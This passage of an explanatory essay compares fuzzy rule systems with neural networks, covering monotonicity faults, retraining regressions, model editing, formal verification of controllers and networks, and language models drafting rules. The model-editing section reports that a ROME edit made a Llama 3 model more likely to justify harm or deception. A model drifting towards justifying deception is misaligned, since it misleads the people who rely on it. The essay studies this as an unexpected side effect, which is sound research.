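Some of the rules draw directly on aviation regulations. For example, the radius for any aircraft is 5,556 metres because European rules require a horizontal separation of three nautical miles. An inspector can easily check the radius against the regulation.

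A reader can also find a probable mistake in the rules. The formulas for obstacles at a medium distance add half the distance to the urgency, so within that range a more distant obstacle gets a higher urgency. Henry and colleagues don't comment on this.

The nine activation rules look sensible:

| | Low urgency | Medium urgency | High urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small radius** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Medium radius** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
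| **Large radius** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rules' conclusions never fall as the radius or the urgency rises. But when Henry and colleagues plotted the output surface, they found that a larger radius or greater urgency could sometimes lower the activation. They hadn't yet tuned the membership functions, and they plan to correct the problem with an optimisation algorithm.

### How sensible rules can produce a dip

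The following made-up example shows how this can happen. It is not Henry and colleagues' diagnosis of their controller. The example has one input and three Gaussian sets, "low", "medium" and "high", centred at 0, 4 and 8 with widths of 3, 1 and 1. The rules output 0 for "low" and 1 for both "medium" and "high".

| Input | Degree of "low" | Degree of "medium" | Degree of "high" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
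| 4 | 0.411 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.97 |

An input of 6 is two widths from the centre of every set, so all three rules fire equally. "Low" gets a third of the weight at 6, compared with 29 per cent at 4, although 6 is further from its centre. This happens because membership falls faster in the two narrow sets than in the wide one.

Giving all three sets the same width removes the dip, because membership in a higher set then always grows relative to membership in a lower one as the input rises. But the designer still has to choose a width, and both obvious choices change other outputs.

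| Input | Original widths (3, 1, 1) | All widths 1 | All widths 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Suppose a controller acts when the output passes 0.5. The original system's output passes 0.5 at an input of 3, and the output of the version with narrow sets passes it at 2. A designer who narrowed the sets only to remove a dip at 6 has also changed the decision for every input between 2 and 3.

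*Only smooth rule bases can generate monotone Mamdani-Assilian models* (Van Broekhoven and De Baets, 2009) shows that ordered terms and monotone rules are not enough to make a Mamdani system monotone, because the operators and the shapes of the output sets also matter. For single-input systems like the one above, Teh, Tay and Lim propose an algorithm that tests the finished system for monotonicity. A system can be monotone without meeting the known conditions that guarantee it.

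### The fault outside the rules

The take-off controller had a worse fault, which nobody could have found by reading its rules. The program that calculates the path was supposed to add a penalty for entering a zone around an obstacle, but the penalty stayed at exactly zero in every simulation. The obstacle constraints therefore had no effect on the path, whatever the fuzzy rules' output, though the path still looked reasonable.

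One sign of the fault was that the path stayed the same when the obstacles moved. Henry and colleagues suspect that the latest versions of two software packages are incompatible, and plan to check this by going back to older versions. They write that the fuzzy part performs "as intended", which seems inconsistent with its non-monotone surface. Even perfect rules would not have protected the drone, because their output had no effect on its path. Moving an obstacle and checking whether the path changes is a simple test of the whole system that requires no knowledge of the rules.

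### Finding the cause in the data

When a neural network makes a wrong prediction, its builder has no obvious number to change. Builders usually look for the cause in the training data, which may contain a faulty measurement or too few examples of similar cases.

Errors in some learned models are easy to trace to the training data. For a single decision tree, the builder can list the training samples it averaged to make a prediction. If there are five and an instrument recorded one sample's K/S as 1.5 instead of 27, the prediction is 5.1 too low. Wang-Mendel rules are even easier to trace, because each comes from one example.

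In a neural network, every training sample can influence every weight. With only 120 dyed samples, the builder can retrain the network 120 times, leaving out a different sample each time, and see which omission changes the bad prediction most. Retraining this often takes far too much computing for large models, so researchers have to estimate the effect of each sample.

If an error violates a known principle, the builder may not need to find its cause. For example, if a dye's colour never gets paler with more heat, the training algorithm can rule out any model that predicts otherwise. It can do this in a linear formula by keeping the coefficient for temperature at zero or above, and in a tree ensemble by rejecting splits that would make the prediction fall as the temperature rises. Such a constraint removes all errors of this type and can also make the model less sensitive to noise. It does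 harm if the principle has exceptions, as does the rule that a colder kiln needs more fuel.

### What retraining can break

Retraining on better data may correct a known error but introduce others. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates of freely available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong, which researchers call negative flips.

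| Task | Share of right answers lost, lowest to highest of five updates |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 24.7–29.3% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 2.6–23.6% |
| Harder maths problems (MATH) | 5.2–55.2% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 10.1–14.0% |

Nearly all the updates raised the overall score. One version of the Mistral model gained 12.7 percentage points on the school maths problems, but it got wrong 132 of the 559 problems that its predecessor had solved.

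These figures probably overstate how much ability the models lost. On multiple-choice questions, the flips were concentrated among answers the old version had been unsure of, and some of those must have been lucky guesses. The flips were less concentrated among unsure answers in maths and programming. The updates were also new versions of the models, so the figures don't show how often a small, targeted fix breaks something.

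Developers can require that retraining keep the share of negative flips at zero or below a set limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that starts from this requirement but relaxes it by training the new model partly to imitate the old one. Preventing negative flips can interfere with new learning. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that must learn additional categories. Its method preserves the margin by which the old categories outscore the others, but the paper notes that the model may then learn the new categories less well.

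Another option is to keep the old version and send it the questions the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 per cent of questions in three cases. Only one case showed a clear improvement, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old version's mistakes cancelled out the benefit.

### Changing the weights directly

Researchers have also tried to correct individual facts in a language model by editing its weights, without retraining. A layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose k represents a question about the capital of Albania, and the layer would need to output v for the model to answer correctly. The simplest correction is

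W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new matrix turns k into exactly v. For any other input q, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk).

The fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. It works much like a rule's share of the weight in a fuzzy system. An input with an overlap of a tenth gets a tenth of the correction, even if it is unrelated to Albania. The ROME method refines the formula to reduce the effect on common inputs.

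Early tests of model-editing methods reported success rates of about 96 per cent. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that a Llama 2 model had got wrong, and found an average success rate of only 38.5 per cent. The earlier tests had hidden many mistakes by feeding the model the words of the correct answer as it wrote and cutting off its output at the right length. The paper found few side effects from single edits, but the average success rate fell to about 10 per cent after 1,000 edits in a row.

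Even a few edits to a language model can have unexpected side effects. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used the editing method ROME to change ten facts in a Llama 3 model and compared its written answers before and after. One language model proposed a difference for each group of related prompts, and another then had to use that description to tell the two versions apart on new prompts. This confirmed a difference in about 41 of 135 groups in one collection, 37 of 50 in a second and 13 of 15 in a third.

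After one edit, about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. The differences were modest, with average AUCs between 0.63 and 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. A standard test that checks only whether the model favors "yes" or "no" showed almost no change.

Newer editing methods do less damage on standard benchmarks. With *FisherEdit* (2026), a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two older methods seriously harmed general abilities when they changed thousands of facts at once, while its own method preserved nearly all of those abilities even with 10,000 edits. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the average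 score on six tasks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for one model and 1.8 for another. However, these results come from fixed benchmarks, and Pope and colleagues found changes that a fixed benchmark had missed.

### Testing after a repair

*KLOD* (2026), another study of editing, notes that small side effects can accumulate over many edits. Besides testing the edit itself, it suggests checking whether the correction also works in other wordings and whether unrelated facts, earlier edits and the model's general abilities remain intact.

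The most useful tests of a correction are often those that check behavior closely related to the original fault. For example, developers may train a language model to keep a correct answer when a user disputes it without offering new information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that this training can also make the model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence. Testing only whether the model keeps its correct answers would miss this side effect.

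A fuzzy rule base needs the same kind of testing, and ripple-down rules build it in by checking each new rule against stored cases. For a small task, a computer can retest either kind of model within seconds by comparing its old and new predictions for thousands of combinations of temperature, time and concentration. The dyer can then look at the ones that changed most. Hand-written rules still have an advantage because the dyer can correct them without new data.

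If 500 randomly chosen cases show no new errors, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a model that handles 10,000 cases a day, that would be up to 60 new errors a day. Some models are simple enough for a solver to search every possible input for a failure, and any failure it finds gives the designer a specific case to repair.

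## What can be proved about each?

Tests can miss a failure no matter how many cases a designer tries, but a proof covers every input in a stated range. A proof requires a specification, which states precisely what the system must always or never do, and a description of the system that a program can analyze. Some fuzzy controllers and some neural networks are simple enough for such proofs.

### Searching for a counterexample

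The usual tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist. To prove a specification, the designer gives the solver the specification's negation and checks that no values satisfy it.

The sour-water controller, for example, lets gas out of a tank when the pressure is too high. A sensible specification is that the outlet never opens by more than 10 per cent while the pressure is below 4 bar. The designer uses the solver to search for a pressure below 4 bar at which the outlet opens further than 10 per cent. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample, and the designer has to repair the controller. If the solver proves that there is none, the specification holds for every pressure below 4 bar. The solver may also run out of time, in which case the specification is neither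 proved nor disproved.

### Turning fuzzy rules into polynomials

A solver must be able to handle the controller's arithmetic. Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft, works well with polynomials, but it can't handle functions such as the sine, as Arnett, Cook and colleagues point out in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*. The exponential in a Gaussian curve causes the same problem, so the eight dyeing rules would need different curves.

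Triangular sets avoid the problem if each triangle falls to zero at its neighbours' peaks. Between two neighbouring peaks, only two sets apply, and their degrees add up to 1. With two inputs, the peaks form a grid, and only four rules fire inside each cell. Let u be how far the first input has moved across the cell, from 0 to 1, and let v be the same for the second input. With the product for AND, the four firing strengths are

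(1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv.

These add up to 1, so the weighted average needs no division. If the four rules conclude in the numbers z₁ to z₄, the output is

y = (1 − u)(1 − v)z₁ + u(1 − v)z₂ + (1 − u)v z₃ + uv z₄.

This multiplies out to a constant, plus a multiple of each input, plus a multiple of their product. If AND is computed as the minimum, the firing strengths no longer add up to 1, and the output is a ratio with more cases to check.

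The triangular dyeing sets from the Wang-Mendel example show how a check works. Medium and high temperature peak at 115 and 130 °C, and medium and high concentration at 3 and 6 per cent. Suppose the rule for a high temperature and a high concentration gives a K/S of 30, and the other three rules in this cell give 15. The formula for the cell is then

K/S = 15 + (temperature − 115) × (concentration − 3) / 3.

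The solver proves that more heat never makes the fabric paler in this cell by searching for a concentration and two temperatures at which the hotter bath gives paler fabric. It finds none, because the concentration there is never below 3. But if the specification requires every bath with at least 4 per cent dye to reach a K/S of 18, the solver can return a counterexample at 115 °C, where the formula gives 15 at any concentration.

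Some properties of such a rule base can be proved without a solver. The output in a cell is an average of four conclusions, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If the conclusions never fall along any row or column of the rule table, the output never falls either. This prevents the dips that sensible rules can produce when Gaussian sets have different widths.

### The inverted pendulum

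Arnett and colleagues tested the method on a controller that keeps a metre-long rod balanced upright by applying a torque at its base. The inputs are the rod's angle and its speed of rotation, each with seven fuzzy sets, which gives 49 rules and a grid of 6 × 6 = 36 cells. The rules came from expert knowledge and a genetic algorithm, so they are partly fitted. In simulations, this controller settled the rod faster than a conventional linear one.

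One specification required negative feedback, meaning that if the rod leans to one side and is moving further that way, the torque must push it back. Z3 found no violation in any of the 36 cells. To test the method, the researchers reversed one rule, and Z3 identified the faulty cell. A reader could have proved this specification from the rule table alone, provided that the sets for "zero" peak at exactly zero. In the relevant parts of the table, every rule pushes the right way except the one for an upright, motionless rod, which applies no torque.

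Stability was harder. The standard method, from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, uses a quantity V that resembles stored energy. V must be zero when the rod is upright and at rest, and positive everywhere else. If V never rises, a rod that starts near this position stays near it. For the fuzzy controller, Arnett and colleagues chose

V = ½ω² + 243(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle in radians and ω is the speed of rotation. They calculated how V changes at many sample points and found no rise. Z3 then found points in eight of the 36 cells where V does rise. (An earlier draft by Arnett and colleagues used a different V, which failed in two cells.) They ran another 5,000 simulations starting in the eight cells, and these suggested that the controller was stable after all. The proof was therefore inconclusive, because a different V might still work.

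The same thing happened with the linear controller, and some algebra shows why. That controller's torque is −113θ − 7.6ω, and the V chosen for it changes at the rate

3ω(116.2 sin θ − 113θ − 7.6ω).

At an angle of 0.1 and a speed of 0.01, this is about 0.007, so V rises slightly. Such points exist only at speeds below about 0.05, in a range that goes up to 1.63, so a coarse set of test points can easily miss them. But the linear controller is stable. A better choice is

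V = ½ω² + 169.5θ² − 14.7(1 − cos θ),

which changes at the rate −22.8ω² and so never rises. Z3 had found a real flaw in the attempted proof but no flaw in the controller. Arnett and colleagues consider the choice of V the main difficulty of the method.

### Stability proofs for Takagi-Sugeno systems

For Takagi-Sugeno systems, a computer can search for V. Suppose each rule describes how the machine and its controller move together when that rule applies:

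IF … THEN x′ = Aᵢx

Here x is a list of quantities such as angle and speed, x′ is their rate of change, and Aᵢ is a matrix of coefficients. The whole system moves according to a weighted average of these formulas. The computer looks for V in the form xᵀPx, with a single matrix P for all the rules. V is positive away from rest if P is positive definite, and it always falls if

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ is negative definite for every rule i.

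The weights in the average are never negative, so if V decreases under every rule, it also decreases under any mixture of them. The requirements that V decrease under each rule are called linear matrix inequalities, and standard software can solve them efficiently.

It isn't enough to show that each rule is stable separately. Take two rules for a system with quantities x and y:

- Rule 1: x′ = −x + 4y and y′ = −y
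- Rule 2: x′ = −x and y′ = 4x − y

Under either rule alone, both quantities eventually shrink to zero. Where the rules fire equally, their average is x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = 2x − y. If x and y start equal, this becomes x′ = x and y′ = y, and both grow without limit, so no single P can work for these two rules.

The proof assumes that the rules describe the real machine accurately. A hand-written controller such as the one for the steam engine includes no such description, which was one of Athans's complaints about Mamdani's method. A stable system can also fail the test, because the test allows for every mixture of rules, including some that the fuzzy sets never produce.

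Researchers have tried to make the test less strict. Arnett and colleagues describe a method by Feng that uses a different V in each region. V can then jump at the borders between regions, so the stability proof needs further analysis. *Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2024) uses information about the fuzzy sets, and *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2023) checks stability only near the resting point.

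### Proofs about a StarCraft controller

The pendulum controller is a single rule base with two inputs. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) applied the method to a fitted fuzzy tree that controls a small battle in the computer game StarCraft 2. Six marines, a medical aircraft and a siege tank face 16 fast-moving aliens. When the game's own software controlled both sides, the human side lost, with at least seven aliens left on average.

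The tree has 150 rules in six rule bases of 25. One rule base moves the marines, one picks their targets and one determines whom the aircraft heals. The other three control the tank by rating how effective a shot would be and how safe it would be for nearby friendly units, then combining the two ratings. People designed this structure, and a genetic algorithm fitted the sets and the rules over 50 generations of 60 candidates. Each candidate played three games and kept its worst score, so training took 9,000 games. The best candidate won with four marines still alive.

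Ernest, Arnett and Phillips also trained two flatter versions. One replaced the tank's three rule bases, with 75 rules in total, with a single rule base of 625 rules. It trailed the tree for most of the training but finished slightly ahead. The other put everything into one rule base. With five sets per input, this would have taken about 39 million rules, too many for the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. They reduced it to four sets per input, or about 4.2 million rules, and it did much worse than the tree. They trained each version only once, so the small lead of the 625-rule version may be due to chance. They kept the tree because it was easier to verify and explain.

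They then checked the trained tree against four specifications. All quantities range from 0 to 1, and a bid measures how strong the case for an action is. The tank fires only if the bid for firing is above 0.5.

| Specification | Result after training | Counterexample | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a marine's health is above 0.75 and nothing is attacking it, the bid to heal it is below 0.25 | Failed | Health 1, no attack, bid 0.3 | Change one rule's conclusion from "low" to "very low" |
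| If a target's health is below 0.15 and another marine is already assigned to it, the bid to shoot it is below 0.25 | Proved | None | None |
| If a tank shot would also hit friendly units, the weakest of them has a health between 0.15 and 0.40, and the shot's effectiveness is below 0.75, the bid to fire is below 0.5 | Failed | Weakest friendly unit 0.25, effectiveness 0.5, bid 0.55 | Lower the output sets of the rule base for safety |
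| If a tank shot would hit any friendly unit, the bid to fire is below 0.5 | Failed | The same case | Retune the tank's rules by hand |

After the repairs, the solver proved the three specifications that had failed. The healing error occurred exactly where a single rule fires, so it was easy to correct, and a person could have found it by reading the rule table. The solver was more useful for the tank, whose bid depends on three rule bases in sequence.

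The ban on hitting friendly units made the tank worse at its job. In a test battle, the tank met this specification throughout, holding its fire while the aliens surrounded and killed the marines. The aliens were then too close for the tank to hit, and the humans lost.

All three researchers work for Thales, which sells the software they used to build and train the tree. They set out to demonstrate the method and did not try to verify any other type of model. Their proofs also cover only the controller's decisions at a single moment. To prove that a marine will survive, they would need to include the rules of the game.

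### Proofs about neural networks

Many neural networks are also made of simple pieces. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are "on", the whole network is a linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, compared with the pendulum controller's 36 cells. Many patterns can never occur, but finding the ones that matter can take a long time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, meaning they may fail to reach an answer even when a proof exists.

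One of the first major successes in verifying neural networks was Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. They used it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

Newer tools save time by calculating bounds. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is x₁ − x₂ + 3, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum is between 2 and 4, so the unit is always on, and the tool can ignore the case where it is off. If the bounds on the final output are too loose to prove the specification, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates tighter bounds for each.

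An annual competition tracks the progress of tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with less than two minutes allowed for each check. They proved 139 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. The table gives the best result by any single tool on some of the problems.

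| Task | Parameters per network | Checks settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a neural controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising small images in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Recognising photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

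The number of parameters in a network can be a misleading measure of how much a tool has proved about it. For image networks, the usual specification is that small changes to one picture don't change the answer. The 18 checks on the largest network concern 18 pictures, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Nobody knows how to write a precise specification for recognising every pedestrian. The specifications for aircraft parts are more like those for a fuzzy controller. Some require the predicted life to stay within a range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges.

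Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to be provably robust, correctly classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, the winning tool could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar classifier trained for changes four times as large scored 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

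Proving something about every possible input to a language model is far harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten items. A method that can only try inputs and look at the outputs might have to try them all.

The verification tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. Most proofs also use exact numbers, while computers round them, so a result very close to a limit may differ in practice. The organisers want the tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

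### Do the proofs depend on rules or on small size?

A solver can prove the same things about a formula whether the formula came from rules or from a network. Some fuzzy systems are equivalent to radial basis function networks, so anything provable about the outputs of one is also provable about the outputs of the other. It also doesn't matter whether a person or an algorithm wrote the rules. An algorithm fitted all the StarCraft rules and helped produce the pendulum rules.

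Size affects how hard a controller is to verify much more than readability does. A flat fuzzy rule base with ten inputs and five triangular sets for each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, cells, and the formula in each cell can have 1,024 terms. It would be much harder to verify than the pendulum controller, even though all its rules are readable. Proofs of the kind that Arnett and colleagues attempted are now possible for small neural networks. Two tools settled all 80 stability checks on the drone controller, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. Those proofs depend on a simplified model of the drone, just as the pendulum study depended on an equation for the rod.

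Fuzzy rules are easier to correct after a check fails. In the StarCraft controller, changing one rule's conclusion corrected the healing error. The developer of a neural network would usually have to retrain it and repeat every check. But *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) mentions a method that uses an SMT solver to adjust a network's weights until the network is guaranteed to give the right outputs for chosen examples.

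The words in fuzzy rules can also help people write specifications. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips took limits such as 0.15 for "very low" health from the peaks of the fuzzy sets. But if the fitted sets don't match what people mean by the words, the specification will contain the same error as the rules.

### Proved but not safe

A drone study shows how a system can satisfy every specification and still fail. In *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) designed hand-written logic for choosing how two small drones avoid each other, and fuzzy rules for controlling how sharply they turn. The specifications required the drones to choose compatible manoeuvres. For example, if one passes in front, the other must pass behind.

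During development, the solver found a case that random tests would almost certainly have missed. Two drones approached head-on, offset by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ degrees. One turned left and the other right, which sent them towards each other. The cause was a range of angles that left out one of its end points. Cook and colleagues corrected it, and the final version satisfied every specification.

They then simulated 25,116 flight hours over Ohio and found two collisions, defined as drones coming within 60 metres of each other. In both cases, the drones were flying side by side and correctly turned away from each other. Each drone could detect only what was in front of it, so they lost sight of each other. With no memory of the encounter, they turned back towards their destinations. This happened repeatedly, and they got closer each time. The specifications covered each individual decision but not the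 result of a series of decisions.

The proofs also covered only pairs of drones. When a drone meets several others, it averages the turns it would make to avoid each one. A left turn to avoid one drone and a right turn to avoid another could cancel out, and the proofs don't rule this out.

Another system, which changed the drones' routes earlier, was switched off in that simulation. With it switched on, there were no collisions in 9,277 hours. This is weak evidence that it helped, because at the rate without it we would expect only 0.74 collisions in that time and would have a 48 per cent chance of seeing none.

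Other failures lie outside the model altogether. No proof about the fuzzy rules would have revealed the software fault in the take-off controller.

One alternative is to prove properties of a simpler controller that can take over from the main one. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe a fallback controller for aircraft that takes over when a collision is about to happen. Its safety proof doesn't depend on the main controller, which could be a large neural network. However, the two controllers can interfere with each other and stop the aircraft from reaching its destination.

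### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities look at the whole system and how its developers built it. For conventional software, American and European authorities accept the DO-178C standard. Developers who follow it connect the code to written requirements and test it thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, allows them to replace some tests with proofs.

Hand-written rules are often easier to trace to requirements than learned weights. Some rules in the take-off controller come straight from regulations, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually doesn't correspond to a requirement of its own. But readable rules don't guarantee approval. Arnett and colleagues wrote in their draft that no verification method for fuzzy controllers had yet been accepted.

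Aircraft manufacturers are also interested in proofs about learned models. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition's networks for predicting the life of aircraft parts. In describing them, it calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that a model has no unintended functions. The company published a report on the subject with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2023.

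### Cheaper proofs about code

Proofs about ordinary software have historically taken a huge amount of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Language models could greatly reduce the work of proving properties of programs. The programming language Dafny uses SMT solvers to automate much of the proof, but programmers often still have to add logical annotations to guide the solver. One proposed tool uses language models to write these annotations.

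Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small, trusted program checks each proof, and if it rejects one, the model can try again. Success depends partly on the programming language. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) cites tests in which language models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The success rate for verification alone in Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

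AI can also help build the verification tools. Two researchers made Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. It came second in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Making code easier to prove correct helps hand-written fuzzy controllers more directly than neural networks. A short program and a table of rules determine most of what such a controller does, and a proof can cover both. A proof about the program that runs a neural network can show that it multiplies the weights correctly, but not that the weights are good. In both cases, someone still has to decide what to prove. Even if their proofs had taken no effort, Cook and colleagues could still have missed the collisions, because they hadn't written a specification for drones that lose sight of each other.

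## Can language models take over the writing of rules?

Language models can draft both rules and proofs. A learned model would then write the system, but the system would still consist of rules that people can read and correct. *Learning Beyond Gradients*, an essay on AI coding agents, argues that many hand-written rules were useful but too expensive to maintain. A coding agent can read a failure, edit the code, add a test and repeat the process. If the essay is right, the main problem with systems like XCON was the cost of labour, which has since fallen sharply.

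### From a language model to an expert system

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe a way to turn a language model's knowledge into an expert system. The result is a file in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. An expert designs the prompts. The user names a topic, such as Plato, and sets how many related concepts to request and how many levels deep to go.
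2. A program asks the language model for related concepts and for the relations between them, with a short explanation of each relation.
3. The program turns every answer into a line of Prolog. For example, "written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare)" records who wrote *Hamlet*.
4. It repeats the request for each new concept down to the chosen level, skips concepts it has already covered and removes duplicates.
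5. It checks the syntax of the file, and an expert reads the lines and corrects any mistakes.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente tried this on 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy. Each topic produced nearly 300 lines, and they checked ten random lines per topic from each model against encyclopaedias and academic sources. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, 248 of the 250 lines were correct, and for GPT-4.1, 249 were.

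These scores are excellent, but the test was easy. Its topics included Plato, Kafka and the First World War, which language models' training data covers extensively. Most of the lines also state facts or connections, whereas a rule in XCON or a kiln controller determines what to do. Garrido-Merchán and Puente confirmed that another 25 files ran without errors, but didn't test whether any produced good advice.

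They also tried to automate the checking by comparing 76 facts with Wikidata, a public database. The comparison confirmed 36 facts and seemed to contradict 26. When they checked those 26 by hand, 24 were correct, so most of the apparent contradictions were errors in the automatic check. In one case, the search for *Hamlet* had found a 1948 film instead of the play.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that GPT-4.1 can generate about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50. At its measured error rate, about 100 of those would be wrong, and an expert would not know which ones. The researchers did not record how long an expert needs to find the errors.

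### Drafting a fuzzy rule base

In *Knowledge Engineering With Large Language Models*, Ioshchikhes, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help build a fuzzy system for a factory line that makes foam panels for aircraft. The system ranks the line's heaters and fans by how much energy they could save. People supplied the nine rules. A small language model running on a local computer translated the rules into Python, proposed the membership functions and wrote a program to plot them. The model therefore did more of the knowledge engineer's job than the expert's.

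If the model's code doesn't compile, a fixed template generates the code instead. An engineer then reviews the result, and the membership functions need the closest attention. One input is the share of a machine's energy that it uses while producing nothing. For one fan this was 8.3 per cent, and the system gave the fan a priority of 0.9 out of 1. The rules give a high priority only if this share is medium or high, so the membership functions must class 8.3 per cent as at least medium. Code with three triangular sets spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent would also compile, but it would class 8.3 per cent as mostly low, and the same nine rules would give the fan a fairly low priority.

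Ioshchikhes and colleagues say their method speeds up development, but they report no working times. They call the language model a proof of concept that they have not validated across different factories.

Kanagawa, an independent engineer, had a worse experience in 2026 when trying to rebuild a fuzzy inference program from a master's thesis written about forty years earlier. The language model seemed to understand the detailed specification but kept rewriting logic that was supposed to stay fixed, and Kanagawa eventually finished the program alone. Kanagawa suspects that language models can't follow such specifications exactly. One failed project can't establish that, and language models have since written a lot of code that passes formal proofs. But the project does show why someone has to compare the model's draft with the specification, even after the model has restated the specification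 correctly.

### Drafted rules against fitted models

Rules drafted by a language model do best when there are hardly any data. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) tests decision trees built with a language model's help against two standard tree ensembles, giving each method two training examples per class. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, starting with the data set where the language model helped most.

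| Data set | Tree built with a language model | CatBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 76.2 | 47.3 | 39.7 |
| Diabetes | 76.4 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| Iris | 94.0 | 82.9 | 76.9 |
| Spambase | 81.1 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| Abalone | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.8 |

The language model contributes general knowledge, much as an expert would. But it may also have seen these data sets or discussions of them during training, since they are public and well known. *Talking Trees* (2025) found that single trees built by language models did not outperform tabular foundation models. The trees' advantage is that an expert can read them and ask for changes in plain language, for example to make the decisions fairer.

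In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two medical datasets that the public can't freely download, to reduce the risk that the language model had memorised the data. One task was to predict depression from blood tests, and the other concerned patients in critical care. The language model receives a statistical summary of the training data and a list of medically plausible thresholds, then writes a set of rules as a Python program. It revises the program in small steps in response to errors, and the system keeps every valid version.

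With ten training cases, the drafted rules had higher F1 scores than CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal lists of rules. They scored 0.623 against 0.411 on depression and 0.685 against 0.520 on critical care. They also beat the other fitted models on both tasks with 10 or 50 cases, not counting one that put every patient in the same class. Several fitted models overtook them with more data.

This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The system also used a separate set of 1,000 labelled cases to guide the revisions and choose the final version, so it relied on far more than ten labels. And half of the test patients had the condition, so a program that simply says "yes" to everyone gets an F1 of

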